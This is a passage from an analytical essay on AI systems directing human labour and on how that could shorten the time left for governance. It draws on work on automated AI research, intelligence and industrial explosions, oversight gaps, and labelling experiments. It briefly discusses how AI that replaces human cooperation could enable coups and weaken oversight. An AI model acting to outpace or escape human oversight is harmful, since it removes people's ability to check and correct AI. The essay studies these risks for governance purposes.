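# AI systems that direct human work: their effect on the pace of AI progress and on the time left for governance

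## What it means for AI to direct human work, and which interval is at issue

In AI-directed human labour, or AI direction for short, an AI system decides what people should do, in what order and to what standard, and people carry it out. In automation, by contrast, the AI system does the work itself, usually on a task that a person has set. Ride-hailing and logistics companies already use a simple form of AI direction. It could also reach the people who develop AI, such as researchers, engineers and data-centre technicians, and the staff who bring new systems into use elsewhere. If AI direction made those people more effective, each generation of AI might follow the last sooner, and governments and the public would have less time to understand a new system before it was in use. People disagree about whether this will happen, and the question is hard to settle because most of the available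 evidence is about automation.

Suppose that on Monday morning a research lead at an AI company asks an AI system to find out by Friday whether a new filter for training data makes a small language model better at algebra. The system plans the week. It assigns the coding to a group of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It assigns one researcher to write 150 algebra problems that appear in no public dataset, and another to read 300 discarded documents and mark those the filter should have kept. It orders a data centre technician to replace a faulty network switch by Tuesday night, because the training runs need the machines connected to it. When a run crashes on Wednesday, the system drops one comparison, moves the document reading earlier and sends everybody a new schedule.

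### Who delegates to whom

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish three kinds of delegation by who hands over a task and who receives it. The imagined week contains all three. A person delegates to an AI system when the lead sets the goal, an AI system delegates to other AI systems when the planner passes on the coding, and an AI system delegates to people when it gives the researchers and the technician their assignments. AI direction is this third kind. They note that the literature has mostly discussed person-to-AI delegation, and they consider the other two kinds just as relevant. They expect AI-to-person delegation to need its own safeguards, and they cite a forecast by Davidson and Hadshar (2025) that "AI-directed human labour" will grow.

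Delegation in their sense includes assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting a job into parts. This helps distinguish direction from advice. If the system had only proposed a plan, and the lead had read it, changed it and handed out the tasks, the authority would have stayed with the lead. In practice the boundary is blurry, because a lead who approves every plan unread has handed the decision to the system, even if the lead is still formally in charge.

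Most published figures describe the other two kinds of delegation. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) collects several of them. By November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase, and OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. These figures measure how much work AI does, but not who decides what that work should be. OpenAI's ratio would be the same whether its researchers wrote all the instructions or received them all.

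Where companies do describe who decides, it is mostly people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that staff supply the goal and Claude can often work out the method. It describes a project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Claude agents designed every experiment and shared findings with one another, while people did little beyond choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric. Much of the research was automated, but people were directing AI, which is the reverse of AI directing human work.

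The effects may also differ in size. Tomašev and colleagues note that people and AI agents work at different speeds and costs, so a plan that uses both has to allow for delays at the human steps. A company can keep adding agents as long as it can pay for the computing power. When AI directs its staff, however, the company still has the same people working the same hours, so any gain must come from a better choice of tasks, less idle time, fewer mistakes, or guidance that lets people do what they could not have done alone. Those gains may be large, but a count of agent workdays does not measure them.

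Directing people takes different abilities, too. A delegator needs an accurate picture of what each worker can do, and Tomašev et al. warn that a highly capable AI delegator may assume skills that the worker lacks. They also borrow from aviation the idea of an authority gradient, a gap in status so large that the junior person doesn't question an instruction that looks wrong. Coding benchmarks test for neither problem. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on AI agents, argues more generally that a stronger model, better software around it, longer tasks and access to a more consequential environment are four separate changes. None implies the others, so a model can reason well and still have no authority to act.

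The automation figures are still somewhat relevant to AI direction. A system that can divide a project among twenty agents and check their work can do part of a manager's job, and some of that skill probably transfers to human teams. But more automation could also reduce the amount of human work that AI directs, because people need no direction on tasks that agents take over.

Most direct evidence on AI delegating work to people comes from ride-hailing and logistics, where algorithms allocate and sequence tasks, set performance measures and enforce rules of conduct. Tomašev and his co-authors note that a growing literature links these systems to stress, health risks and worse jobs. These cases show that software can direct large numbers of people. But telling a driver to fetch a passenger, a short task with an obvious result, is very different from deciding what a scientist should investigate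 next.

### One turn of the progress cycle

The progress cycle is the loop in which better AI helps people or machines build even better AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the central work between two roles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results, rank ideas and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running, fix bugs and assemble datasets. The algebra filter can illustrate one turn of the loop.

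An experiment starts with an idea, such as a researcher's suspicion that the old filter throws away useful worked solutions. Someone then has to choose which experiment to run, because there are more ideas than the team can test. Anthropic reports that its staff have far more new ideas and tools than it has the capacity to pursue, and that people are still better than its models at choosing problems. AI direction would have the most effect at this step, because the choice of experiment determines what a team does for days or weeks. A system that ranked the candidate experiments and assigned each to a researcher would be directing people, while one that ran them all itself would be automating their work.

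In coding, the human work left is largely review. Anthropic found that as Claude produced more code, human review became a bottleneck. An AI system could direct the reviewers by deciding which changes most need a person's attention.

The experiment then waits for compute, the processing power of the company's chips. An AI system could reorder the queue or send a technician to the rack that is holding it up, but giving people better instructions could not make a run finish much sooner on the same chips. AI direction shortens a step only where the delay comes from waiting for people. That is more likely in analysis, where somebody must read the results and decide which to trust. An AI system could tell a researcher to repeat one comparison or to check fifty answers by hand.

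If the filter works, it goes into the training run of a full-sized model, along with other improvements that have passed their tests. Engineers watch the run for faults, and an AI system could direct them first to the fault that wastes the most compute. Staff, and sometimes outside testers, then evaluate the new model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. An AI system could assign this work too, though it would then be directing the people whose job is to check AI.

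Internal use begins when the company's own staff start working with the model, which Toner and her co-authors report often happens before the public release. Rollout comes last, when outside users get the system and rearrange their own work around it. AI direction could speed up the people doing this. One turn of the loop is complete before rollout, once the new model helps staff with the next round of ideas and code, even if nobody outside the company has seen it.

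### Time between releases and time between advances

People who say that AI advances are coming faster may mean that companies release models more often, or that a given amount of progress takes less time. Releases can become more frequent without faster progress, because a company can divide the same progress into many small releases or a few large ones. For AI systems that direct human work, the relevant interval between advances is the time it takes to gain a fixed amount of capability.

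One scale for measuring that interval is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes by combining scores from many benchmarks into a single number. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 20 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024. The table lists the models that set a new record on the index over one half-year.

| Model | Release | Score | Days since previous record | Points gained |
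|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | | |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 | 61 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 42 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | 23 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | 56 | 1.2 |

After GPT-5, a new record-holder appeared every six or seven weeks on average, but the best score rose only about six points over the whole half-year. If OpenAI had never released GPT-5 Pro, the average gap between records would have been longer, but the February score would have been the same. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.3 Codex runs from 153.7 to 159.7, so a gain of one or two points between neighbouring releases may be mostly noise. The pattern is clearer over longer periods. Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared, the best score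 has risen in a nearly straight line by about 14 points a year.

The interval is then the gain divided by the rate. A gain of seven points at 14 points a year takes half a year. At 1.9 times that rate, or 26.6 points a year, the same gain would take about 3.2 months. The factor of 1.9 is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, of how much progress had sped up on Anthropic's own version of the index, as EconoTimes reported in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The estimate compares one company's models with its earlier ones, so the 3.2 months is an illustration, not a measurement of the whole field.

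The index is limited as a measure of progress because, like benchmarks in general, it favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. A seven-point gain may therefore correspond to different gains in usefulness at real work at different times. In an earlier study of whether AI capabilities had accelerated, Epoch AI used the index alongside three other measures. One was METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% reliability. On that scale a fixed gain is a doubling of task length, and the interval is the doubling time. The index is still convenient for comparing the pace of AI with the pace of institutions, because its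 recent trend is close to a straight line and a number of points converts directly into months.

### Governance time and internal use

Governance time is the time available to evaluate a system, understand its effects and set rules before it is in wide use. For an outside body such as a regulator, it starts when the body learns enough to begin work and ends when the system is in wide use. A shorter interval between advances puts pressure on governance time because the next system arrives while people are still examining the last. Toner and colleagues list this among the main risks of automating AI research, because researchers, executives, policymakers and the public would all find it harder to notice and understand what new systems can do, and to intervene. Some institutions cannot speed up in response. Anthropic gives the example of a country that cannot hold elections sooner than its constitution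 dictates, however much intelligence is available.

For some effects, governance time has to be counted from before a model's public release. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, gives it to its researchers at once and releases it in April. The researchers spend those three months using it to test ideas for its successor. A regulator who starts work in April may still have time to set rules for the public's use of the model, but had no time to govern its use inside the company, which has already shaped the next model. Toner and her co-authors add that faster research could widen the gap between the models inside companies and those available outside, and that a company may keep its best model to itself for longer when the model gives it an edge in research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) mentions a proposal for a mandatory lag before a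 company may use a new model for AI research, which would create some governance time before the model can help build its successor.

Less time can still allow as much oversight. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. More automation can widen this gap by producing more work than people can review, or narrow it if AI tools help reviewers get through more in the same time. But those tools are of little use to outsiders who lack the information to put into them, and outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

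A case from 2026 illustrates the delays. In August, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, with a section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. At 14 points a year, the best score on the Epoch index rises by a little over four points in that time. METR had far better access than most outsiders get, but the public saw only part of what it learned. METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

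## Three views of what AI direction does to the pace of progress

METR published its review of Anthropic's July models after 113 days. If AI direction makes each new generation of models arrive sooner, a delay of that length will matter more. Some writers give reasons to think that AI direction would speed up the progress cycle and leave less time for governance. Sceptics think that other limits set the pace, such as how quickly organisations and laws change. A third view is that AI direction would help governance, because a period in which AI still needs people to carry out the work would be slower and easier to see than full automation. Few people have written about AI direction at any length, so all three views rely heavily on arguments about automation.

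### More output, then more computing power

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, describe in some detail how AI could direct human workers in physical production. They use "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise in AI's cognitive abilities that begins once AI can automate human labour and so help to improve itself. An industrial explosion is the physical counterpart, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to start later than the intelligence explosion, to go more slowly at first, and to pass through three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers. Then robots replace the workers, and factories can reproduce themselves without human help. Finally, nanotechnology lets very small machines build almost anything that physics allows.

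AI direction comes before capable robots because it needs only cognitive advances. Training robots requires data on physical tasks, which is expensive to gather, and even after a perfect humanoid robot is designed, manufacturers will need years to make millions of them. Human workers can already do physical work. Davidson and Hadshar imagine them wearing phones whose cameras and microphones let an AI system follow each person's work. The system could advise each worker in real time and use the data to find improvements for a whole factory. It could also coordinate many people on a complicated project, adjusting the plan as they progress.

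They estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold. Three factors go into the figure.

| Source of the gain | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2x | Pay differences between US labourers, and studies of how much output varies within a firm |
| Better-run organisations | about 3x | Studies of how much productivity varies between firms |
| More manual workers | about 2x | None cited |

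For individual workers, they start from the gap between average and excellent performance. US labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. If performance follows a normal distribution, a worker three standard deviations above the mean would produce 1.6 times the average, and a similar study implies 1.9 times. An AI system that brought everybody up to that level would come close to doubling output per worker. This estimate assumes that instructions can pass on whatever makes the best workers good, which is a large step from the data because some of the difference may come from strength, motivation or years of practice.

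The threefold gain for organisations comes from the same kind of reasoning. According to the three papers behind the estimate, improving a firm's productivity by two standard deviations would multiply it by between 1.7 and 3.7. The estimate uses two standard deviations rather than three because AI could quickly improve a firm's planning but, without advanced robotics, could do much less to improve its equipment.

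The last doubling comes from adding workers, not from making anyone more productive. Once AI does most cognitive work, they expect many office workers to move into manual jobs, and they write that this "could easily be another 2X". The three factors multiply to twelve, which they round to ten. Better direction accounts for a factor of about six.

Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They also use the same numbers more cautiously elsewhere in the paper. When they estimate how quickly robot factories could double in number, they consider applying the full sixfold gain from better workers and better firms, but judge that too aggressive because factories are hard to build quickly. They use a factor of two to four instead.

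Even a tenfold rise would be a one-off gain, since there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. It could still speed up the progress cycle if some of the extra output went into power stations, chip factories and data centres. With more energy and chips, AI companies could run more experiments and train larger models, and the better models could direct the next round of construction. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to feed back into AI progress in this way. They do not estimate how much of the effect would come before robots took over the building work from people.

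The extra output might also take time to reach the chip industry. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, a later model of a fully automated economy, starts from the current US economy, which produces a lot for consumers and comparatively little machinery and raw metal. Each sector can grow only as fast as its existing capacity and its suppliers allow, so the economy cannot start growing rapidly at once. A human workforce directed by AI would start with the same shortage of machines.

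In Davidson and Hadshar's sequence, AI systems direct human work once the intelligence explosion is already under way, and people do physical work because their cognitive labour is no longer useful. AI direction then extends the acceleration from software into the physical world. Their tenfold estimate does not apply to the very different case of an AI system that tells researchers at an AI company what to study next.

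### A century of progress in a decade

The argument that governance would lose time comes mainly from MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the years since 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that the participants would probably have taken a very different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

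People would not speed up as the technology does. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the situation to a century of normal progress in which everybody is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions also keep fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and in 2020 its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine came almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Digital technologies already develop faster than the rules for them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technological explosion to make this "pacing problem" ten times worse. AI advisers might help officials decide well, but the officials would still have to read, think and meet.

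Their case for the compressed decade rests on a standard economic model of how research effort turns into technology:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, reflects how researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another. The exponent β, set at 2.4, reflects how new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. When research effort grows at a steady rate, technology grows at λ/β times that rate. If effort grows 4% a year, roughly its average over the past century, technology grows 1.25% a year.

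For progress to be ten times that fast, research effort would first have to jump about 21.5-fold, because ten times the progress takes more than ten times the effort when some of the work is duplicated. It would then have to grow by 40% a year to offset ideas becoming harder to find. Together, these increases would multiply research effort by about 620 over a decade. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold every year for ten years after AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in total. In the model, that is enough for more than 300 years of progress.

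Research also needs laboratories, equipment and experiments that take time, such as drug trials on people. They allow for this by raising the required growth in effort to about 10,000-fold, which their conservative scenario still far exceeds. They also expect AI to design much better experiments, and they describe a way to run more of them. People would first move into experimental work, perhaps managed by AI scientists, and robots would take over later. AI systems could also manage the people who build the first general-purpose robots.

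In these passages, AI direction matters more than a one-time gain would suggest. When thinking is abundant, the scarce resource is people who can handle equipment, so making them more productive eases the constraint on everything else. A modest improvement in how technicians work could then allow a large amount of automated research to go ahead that had been waiting for them.

Neither pair of authors makes the whole argument that AI direction of human work would leave less time for governance. Davidson and Hadshar connect AI direction to output, and output to computing power. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why fast progress would overwhelm institutions, but attribute most of the speed to automated research. Their forecast is conditional on countries and companies continuing to scale up AI without an agreement to slow down, and they do not claim that faster progress would be worse overall.

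### Limits other than the supply of labour

The sceptics at the July 2025 Georgetown workshop had several reasons to doubt a runaway acceleration. Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past one another because they expected automation to proceed in different ways, and sorted those expectations into four models.

In the "explosion" model, AI at first makes research perhaps 20% more productive, then takes over more of the work and raises productivity 10-fold, then 100-fold, then 1,000-fold. Faster progress removes each bottleneck soon after it appears. The "fizzle" model begins the same way, but each round of automated research yields too little improvement to sustain the next, and capabilities level off early.

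The workshop's third model is named after Amdahl's law, the computer science principle that the parts of a process that have not been sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose coding and running experiments take up 80% of a research project's time, and AI makes them ten times faster while the other 20% takes as long as before. The project now takes 28% of its original time, so it is about 3.6 times faster. Even if coding and experiments took no time, the project would be only five times faster.

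AI direction complicates this argument because it affects the work that people still do. If guidance from an AI system halved the time that people needed for the remaining 20%, the project would take 18% of its original time, and the speed-up would rise from 3.6 to about 5.6. Whether such guidance is possible depends on why people still do the work. Toner and colleagues give two examples of work that AI might fail to automate: operating data centres and devising entirely new research programmes. An AI system could plan a technician's repairs well even if it could not carry them out. However, if it could not devise a good research programme, it could offer little guidance to a scientist who can.

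Finally, in the "expanding pie" model, people remain central because progress keeps requiring new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress could still be very rapid. An AI system would also have many people to direct, though much of their work would be work the system could not yet do itself.

The workshop's list of possible bottlenecks includes computing power and messy tasks, which have vague goals, depend on a lot of context or lack a clear test of success. AI companies may also lack data about other industries. They can record everything their own researchers do, but they know much less about how a farm or a hospital works, so they might automate AI research and still struggle to make the resulting systems useful elsewhere.

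Salvaggio (2026) makes a recent version of the sceptical case in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a commentary for Tech Policy Press. Salvaggio attributes much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks whether the model's answer is right, and training then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to right answers. This method works well for code but not for deciding which question deserves a year of work, so progress in coding need not bring progress in choosing questions.

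As evidence, Salvaggio cites a 2026 experiment in which AI agents took on research questions from unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design a study, carry it out and interpret the results, and the people who wrote the papers graded the agents' work. The agents managed the engineering but made poor use of feedback and kept going with approaches that had plainly failed. These weaknesses would matter at least as much in a system that directed people, because its staff would spend weeks on experiments that should have been cancelled. Salvaggio also worries that agents built from the same model will converge on the same ideas, so adding more agents would add little variety. Human staff might add some variety if the system let them use their own judgement.

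New evidence may not settle the dispute soon. Toner and her co-authors give the example of AI models that struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. A sceptic could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while somebody who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and expect the models to improve quickly. Similarly, a growing list of automated tasks could mean that the rest will soon be automated, or only that the easy ones were automated first. Despite their disagreement, most participants agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one.

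### Slow diffusion through institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the main limit comes later, in the time society takes to make use of a technology. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they distinguish four processes. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns them into products. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, sometimes only after firms, social norms and laws have changed. These processes run at different speeds, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

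In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they write that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing quickly, because benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it. Many decisions lie between a new capability and its effects on society, and a person, firm or government can intervene at each one. They therefore worry less about the speed of development and want policy to concentrate on deployment.

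They use the same reasoning to answer people who expect AI to improve itself. Many limits on what AI can do lie outside the system, so it could not remove them by improving its own design. They mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the consequences of failing to modernise are enormous and obvious. They have also found that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made fast. The slow parts are often slow because of regulation or other outside constraints.

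AI direction could loosen some of these limits. Diffusion takes time partly because people have to learn to use a tool and change their routines, and an AI system that coached staff might shorten that time. But a hospital that needs a regulator's approval would still have to wait for it, however well an AI system organised the staff.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a shorter interval between advances reduces governance time less than it first seems to. Governance time ends when a system is in wide use, so slow diffusion extends it. A regulator might have to deal with several generations of models at once and still have years to act before any of them changed medicine or law. But slow diffusion gives little extra time to govern how AI companies use their own models, because their staff are few, skilled and eager to use new models, and face few of the barriers that slow other users.

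Narayanan and Kapoor also object to measuring adoption by how many people have access to a feature. They call that deployment, whereas diffusion depends on how many people use the feature, for how long and for what. Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used a reasoning model on a given day, although such models had been available for almost a year. GPT-5, which switches between models automatically, then raised their use sharply. The earlier figure is a poor guide to use in late 2026, but the distinction still holds. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that new capabilities now reach users immediately, which probably makes diffusion slightly faster than in the past.

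Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, regards recursive self-improvement as a central point of disagreement and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay barely mentioned it. They reply that the AI field is nowhere near achieving it, but acknowledge in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody does. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that institutions slow diffusion, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate what AI will do.

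### A slower and more visible stage

A more hopeful view of AI direction starts from the same human limits. While AI still depends on people to carry out its plans, progress can move no faster than those people can adapt, and many of them can see what is happening. No author states this view in full, and its parts come from writers who were mostly making other arguments.

Davidson and Hadshar think companies could in principle introduce AI-directed labour quite quickly, but that the actual speed will depend on "human adaptability, regulation and other human factors". They do not elaborate, but adaptability could include workers accepting constant monitoring and learning to act on the system's advice, and office staff retraining for manual jobs. Regulation could include the laws on safety, privacy and working hours that inspectors already enforce.

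MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect the industrial explosion to begin gradually, because people will have to help build the first sophisticated robots. Toner and colleagues identify another possible delay, which is that AI systems that can automate AI research may still need large amounts of new data, or a long period of trial and error, before they work well in other fields. The resulting lag between automation inside AI companies and effects outside them could give governments time to respond.

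A shortage of skilled workers would also slow construction. If data centres need electricians, the pace of building depends on how many electricians there are and how many hours they can work, and a company can't copy an experienced electrician the way it copies a model.

Human workers also learn about a project and can tell others about it. If an AI system directed 3,000 workers to build a very large data centre for an AI company, the workers would know roughly what they were building and how fast the work was going. They would talk to their families, their unions and safety inspectors, and some might talk to journalists. Far fewer people would know about the project if robots did the same work behind a fence. The same applies inside the company's research group. Toner and her co-authors list stronger protection for whistleblowers as one option for policymakers, and such protection is useful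 only while there are employees who know enough to report a problem.

People can also refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to take control of a country, argues that this ability has been a check on power, because anyone seizing power has so far needed the cooperation of many others, including soldiers and officials. AI that could replace them would remove the check. Applied to AI development, the argument implies that a company whose AI system still relies on human staff must keep those staff willing, and that full automation would remove this need. However, the report is about coups, and extending its argument to the pace of AI research is an inference. The inference also assumes that people who see only their own small task would recognise when to refuse.

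There are good reasons to doubt that governments would gain much. Davidson and Hadshar describe equipment that most workers already carry, a phone with a camera and a microphone, so a determined employer could start soon. They also suggest that AI direction might make workers more interchangeable. A worker who is easy to replace takes a greater risk by refusing an instruction. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that strict rules in some countries may not hold back industrial growth for long, because only a few countries would need to opt out and the advantages to them would be obvious.

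Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct manual workers on a large scale only after the intelligence explosion has begun. Human workers would then slow the building of factories and power stations, while AI went on improving its own software with little human involvement. A government that monitored only construction could miss the most important changes, which would happen on existing computers.

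The hopeful view is also compatible with the expectation of faster progress. Progress under AI direction could be slower than under full automation and still much faster than it is now. Whether a stage of AI direction helped governance would depend on how long it lasted and whether it replaced full automation or only came before it.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about facts, starting with how well AI systems direct people. In their estimate, Davidson and Hadshar assume that an AI system can bring an average worker nearly to the level of the best and run a firm about as well as the top firms are run. If AI instructions help only a little, or lead people into mistakes, direction will not speed up the cycle much, although automation still could.

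How much work AI systems already direct also matters, especially inside AI companies. The effects should begin to appear in company data where AI already sets many of the tasks. Where people still set nearly all of them, any recent acceleration must have come from something else, and the effects of AI direction on AI research are still a forecast.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, extra research effort speeds up technological growth, with diminishing returns. In AI research, a shortage of computing power for experiments might weaken this link further, so that doubling what researchers achieve would shorten the interval between advances by much less than half. The record of recent AI progress offers a partial test. A sustained acceleration that researchers could trace to AI would count against the fizzle model, but Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it without changing their view of AI's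 effects on society.

Their view depends more on whether rollout speeds up too. If hospitals, schools and government offices take as long to adopt each new system as they did the last, faster research will mostly produce a backlog of unused capabilities. That backlog may be small if AI systems can guide staff through the change.

Whether the extra time is enough also depends on how long oversight takes. Suppose a government needs three years to pass a law and put it into effect. An extra six months in which AI still depends on human workers would not be enough for a new law, though it might be enough to enforce existing ones. An extra five years would be enough for both.

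## How well AI systems direct people

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better direction could raise output about sixfold, assuming that AI systems make very good managers. Researchers have tested small parts of that assumption. In the most careful experiments, an AI model sorts photographs into those it should label itself and those it should leave to a person. Studies of volunteer science projects and a biology laboratory involve work closer to research, and in 2026 a start-up let AI agents run a café and a shop with human staff. These cases are more like real management than photo labelling is, but they lack a human manager doing the same job for comparison, so it is harder to tell what the AI contributed.

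### Knowing when to hand over a task

In *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022) found that people and an existing AI image classifier could label photographs more accurately together than the AI could alone, but only when the AI chose which photographs to hand over to them. They recruited 449 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each person saw up to 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects and picked one of ten possible labels for each.

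One group worked alone. Another could pass any photograph to the AI, whose overall accuracy they knew, and earned five cents for each right answer, whether it was theirs or the AI's. In the last arrangement, the AI did the delegating. It kept a photograph if it estimated its chance of being right at 71.7% or more, the average accuracy of people working alone. Otherwise the person's answer counted. In 2021 the team repeated the comparison with about 300 people, using low-resolution copies of the photographs, to see whether the AI could still delegate well on harder material than it had trained on.

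| Who labels, and who decides | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy, low-resolution copies |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% | 48.1% |
| AI alone | 77.0% | 54% |
| People choose what to pass to the AI | 74.0% | 51.2% |
| AI chooses what to pass to people | 87.0% | about 63% |

On the original photographs, delegating to people raised the AI's accuracy by ten percentage points, even though the average person was less accurate than the AI. Accuracy fell with only 3 of the 146 people paired with it. If every photograph had gone to whichever of the two would label it correctly, accuracy would have been 89.9%, so the AI's simple rule achieved most of the possible gain. People who could delegate to the AI were less accurate than they would have been if they had delegated every photograph. They scored 2.4 points higher than people working alone, a difference small enough to be chance.

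The difference comes from how well each side could judge its own answers. The classifier gives every possible label a score, which works as an estimate of the chance that the label is right. Its top scores averaged 0.769 over the 100 photographs, and it got 77 right, so a low score was a useful sign that it needed help.

People had no such reliable signal. In a second experiment, Fügener and colleagues asked 453 people to rate their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. On easier photographs, people felt surer about the ones they more often got right. On the 41 photographs that fewer than 70% of people could label correctly, certainty had almost no relation to accuracy. Participants were willing to use the AI. When the researchers explained a good rule for delegating, the share of photographs people passed to the AI rose from 13% to 34%, but accuracy only rose from 74.8% to 76.7%.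 In another group, software passed the AI every photograph a person was less than certain about, and accuracy reached 77.5%, about what the AI achieved alone. In a later experiment, people saw the correct answer after every photograph, but their delegation did not improve.

However, no AI model assigned anyone work in real time. The people in the AI-delegation group labelled all 100 photographs without knowing that an AI was involved, and the researchers worked out afterwards which answers the AI would have used. The 87% figure therefore measures how well the AI chose, not how people behave when a machine gives them work. The method also required an estimate of people's average accuracy, which came from the group working alone. This estimate did not need to be exact, since any threshold between 65% and 81% gave a combined accuracy above 84%.

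*Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) tested how people respond when they know that an AI model is choosing their work. The model learned to label distorted photographs, and it learned from records of other people's answers to predict which photographs a person would label correctly. It delegated a photograph when it predicted that the person was more likely to be right than it was. Each of the 196 participants labelled 20 photographs. One group knew that the AI had chosen their photographs, a second group received AI-chosen photographs without being told, and a third labelled a random selection.

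The group that knew about the AI labelled 84.5% of its photographs correctly, compared with 67.1% for the group with random photographs. This 17-point gap doesn't show that anybody got better at labelling, because the AI had picked the first group's photographs to suit people. A fairer comparison covers all the photographs. The AI and its human helpers together got 80.0% right, and the AI alone got 75.8%. The AI alone got only 60% right on the photographs it delegated, so these figures imply that it delegated about one in six.

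People who knew an AI had chosen their photographs were also more satisfied, at 3.65 out of 5, than people given random photographs, at 3.35. People with AI-chosen photographs were more confident in their own ability, and Hemmer and colleagues think this explains most of the difference. The group that did not know about the AI was just as accurate and almost as satisfied, at 3.62, so people probably liked getting photographs they could recognise. The labelling took ten minutes, so it is weak evidence of how people would feel after a year with an AI manager.

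In both experiments people were always free to label the next photograph, but at work they usually have to stop doing something else to help an AI. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this problem for a person who supervises several AI agents and can answer only one question at a time. Each agent can carry on with its work, look for the missing information itself or ask. An agent that finds the information itself leaves the person more attention for the others, so whether it should ask depends partly on what the others need. A rule that only compares the AI's accuracy with a person's leaves out this demand on the person's attention, which could be large at an AI company where a few senior researchers answer questions from hundreds of agents.

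### Managing volunteers

Choosing who labels a photograph is only a small part of management. Maximilian Koehler and Henry Sauermann of the business school ESMT Berlin studied how algorithms manage crowd and citizen science projects, where many people, often with very different skills, contribute to research. ESMT Berlin's *AI can take over key management roles in scientific research* (2024) describes five functions that algorithms performed in these projects: dividing and allocating work, directing people in how to do it, coordinating contributions, keeping people motivated and helping them learn.

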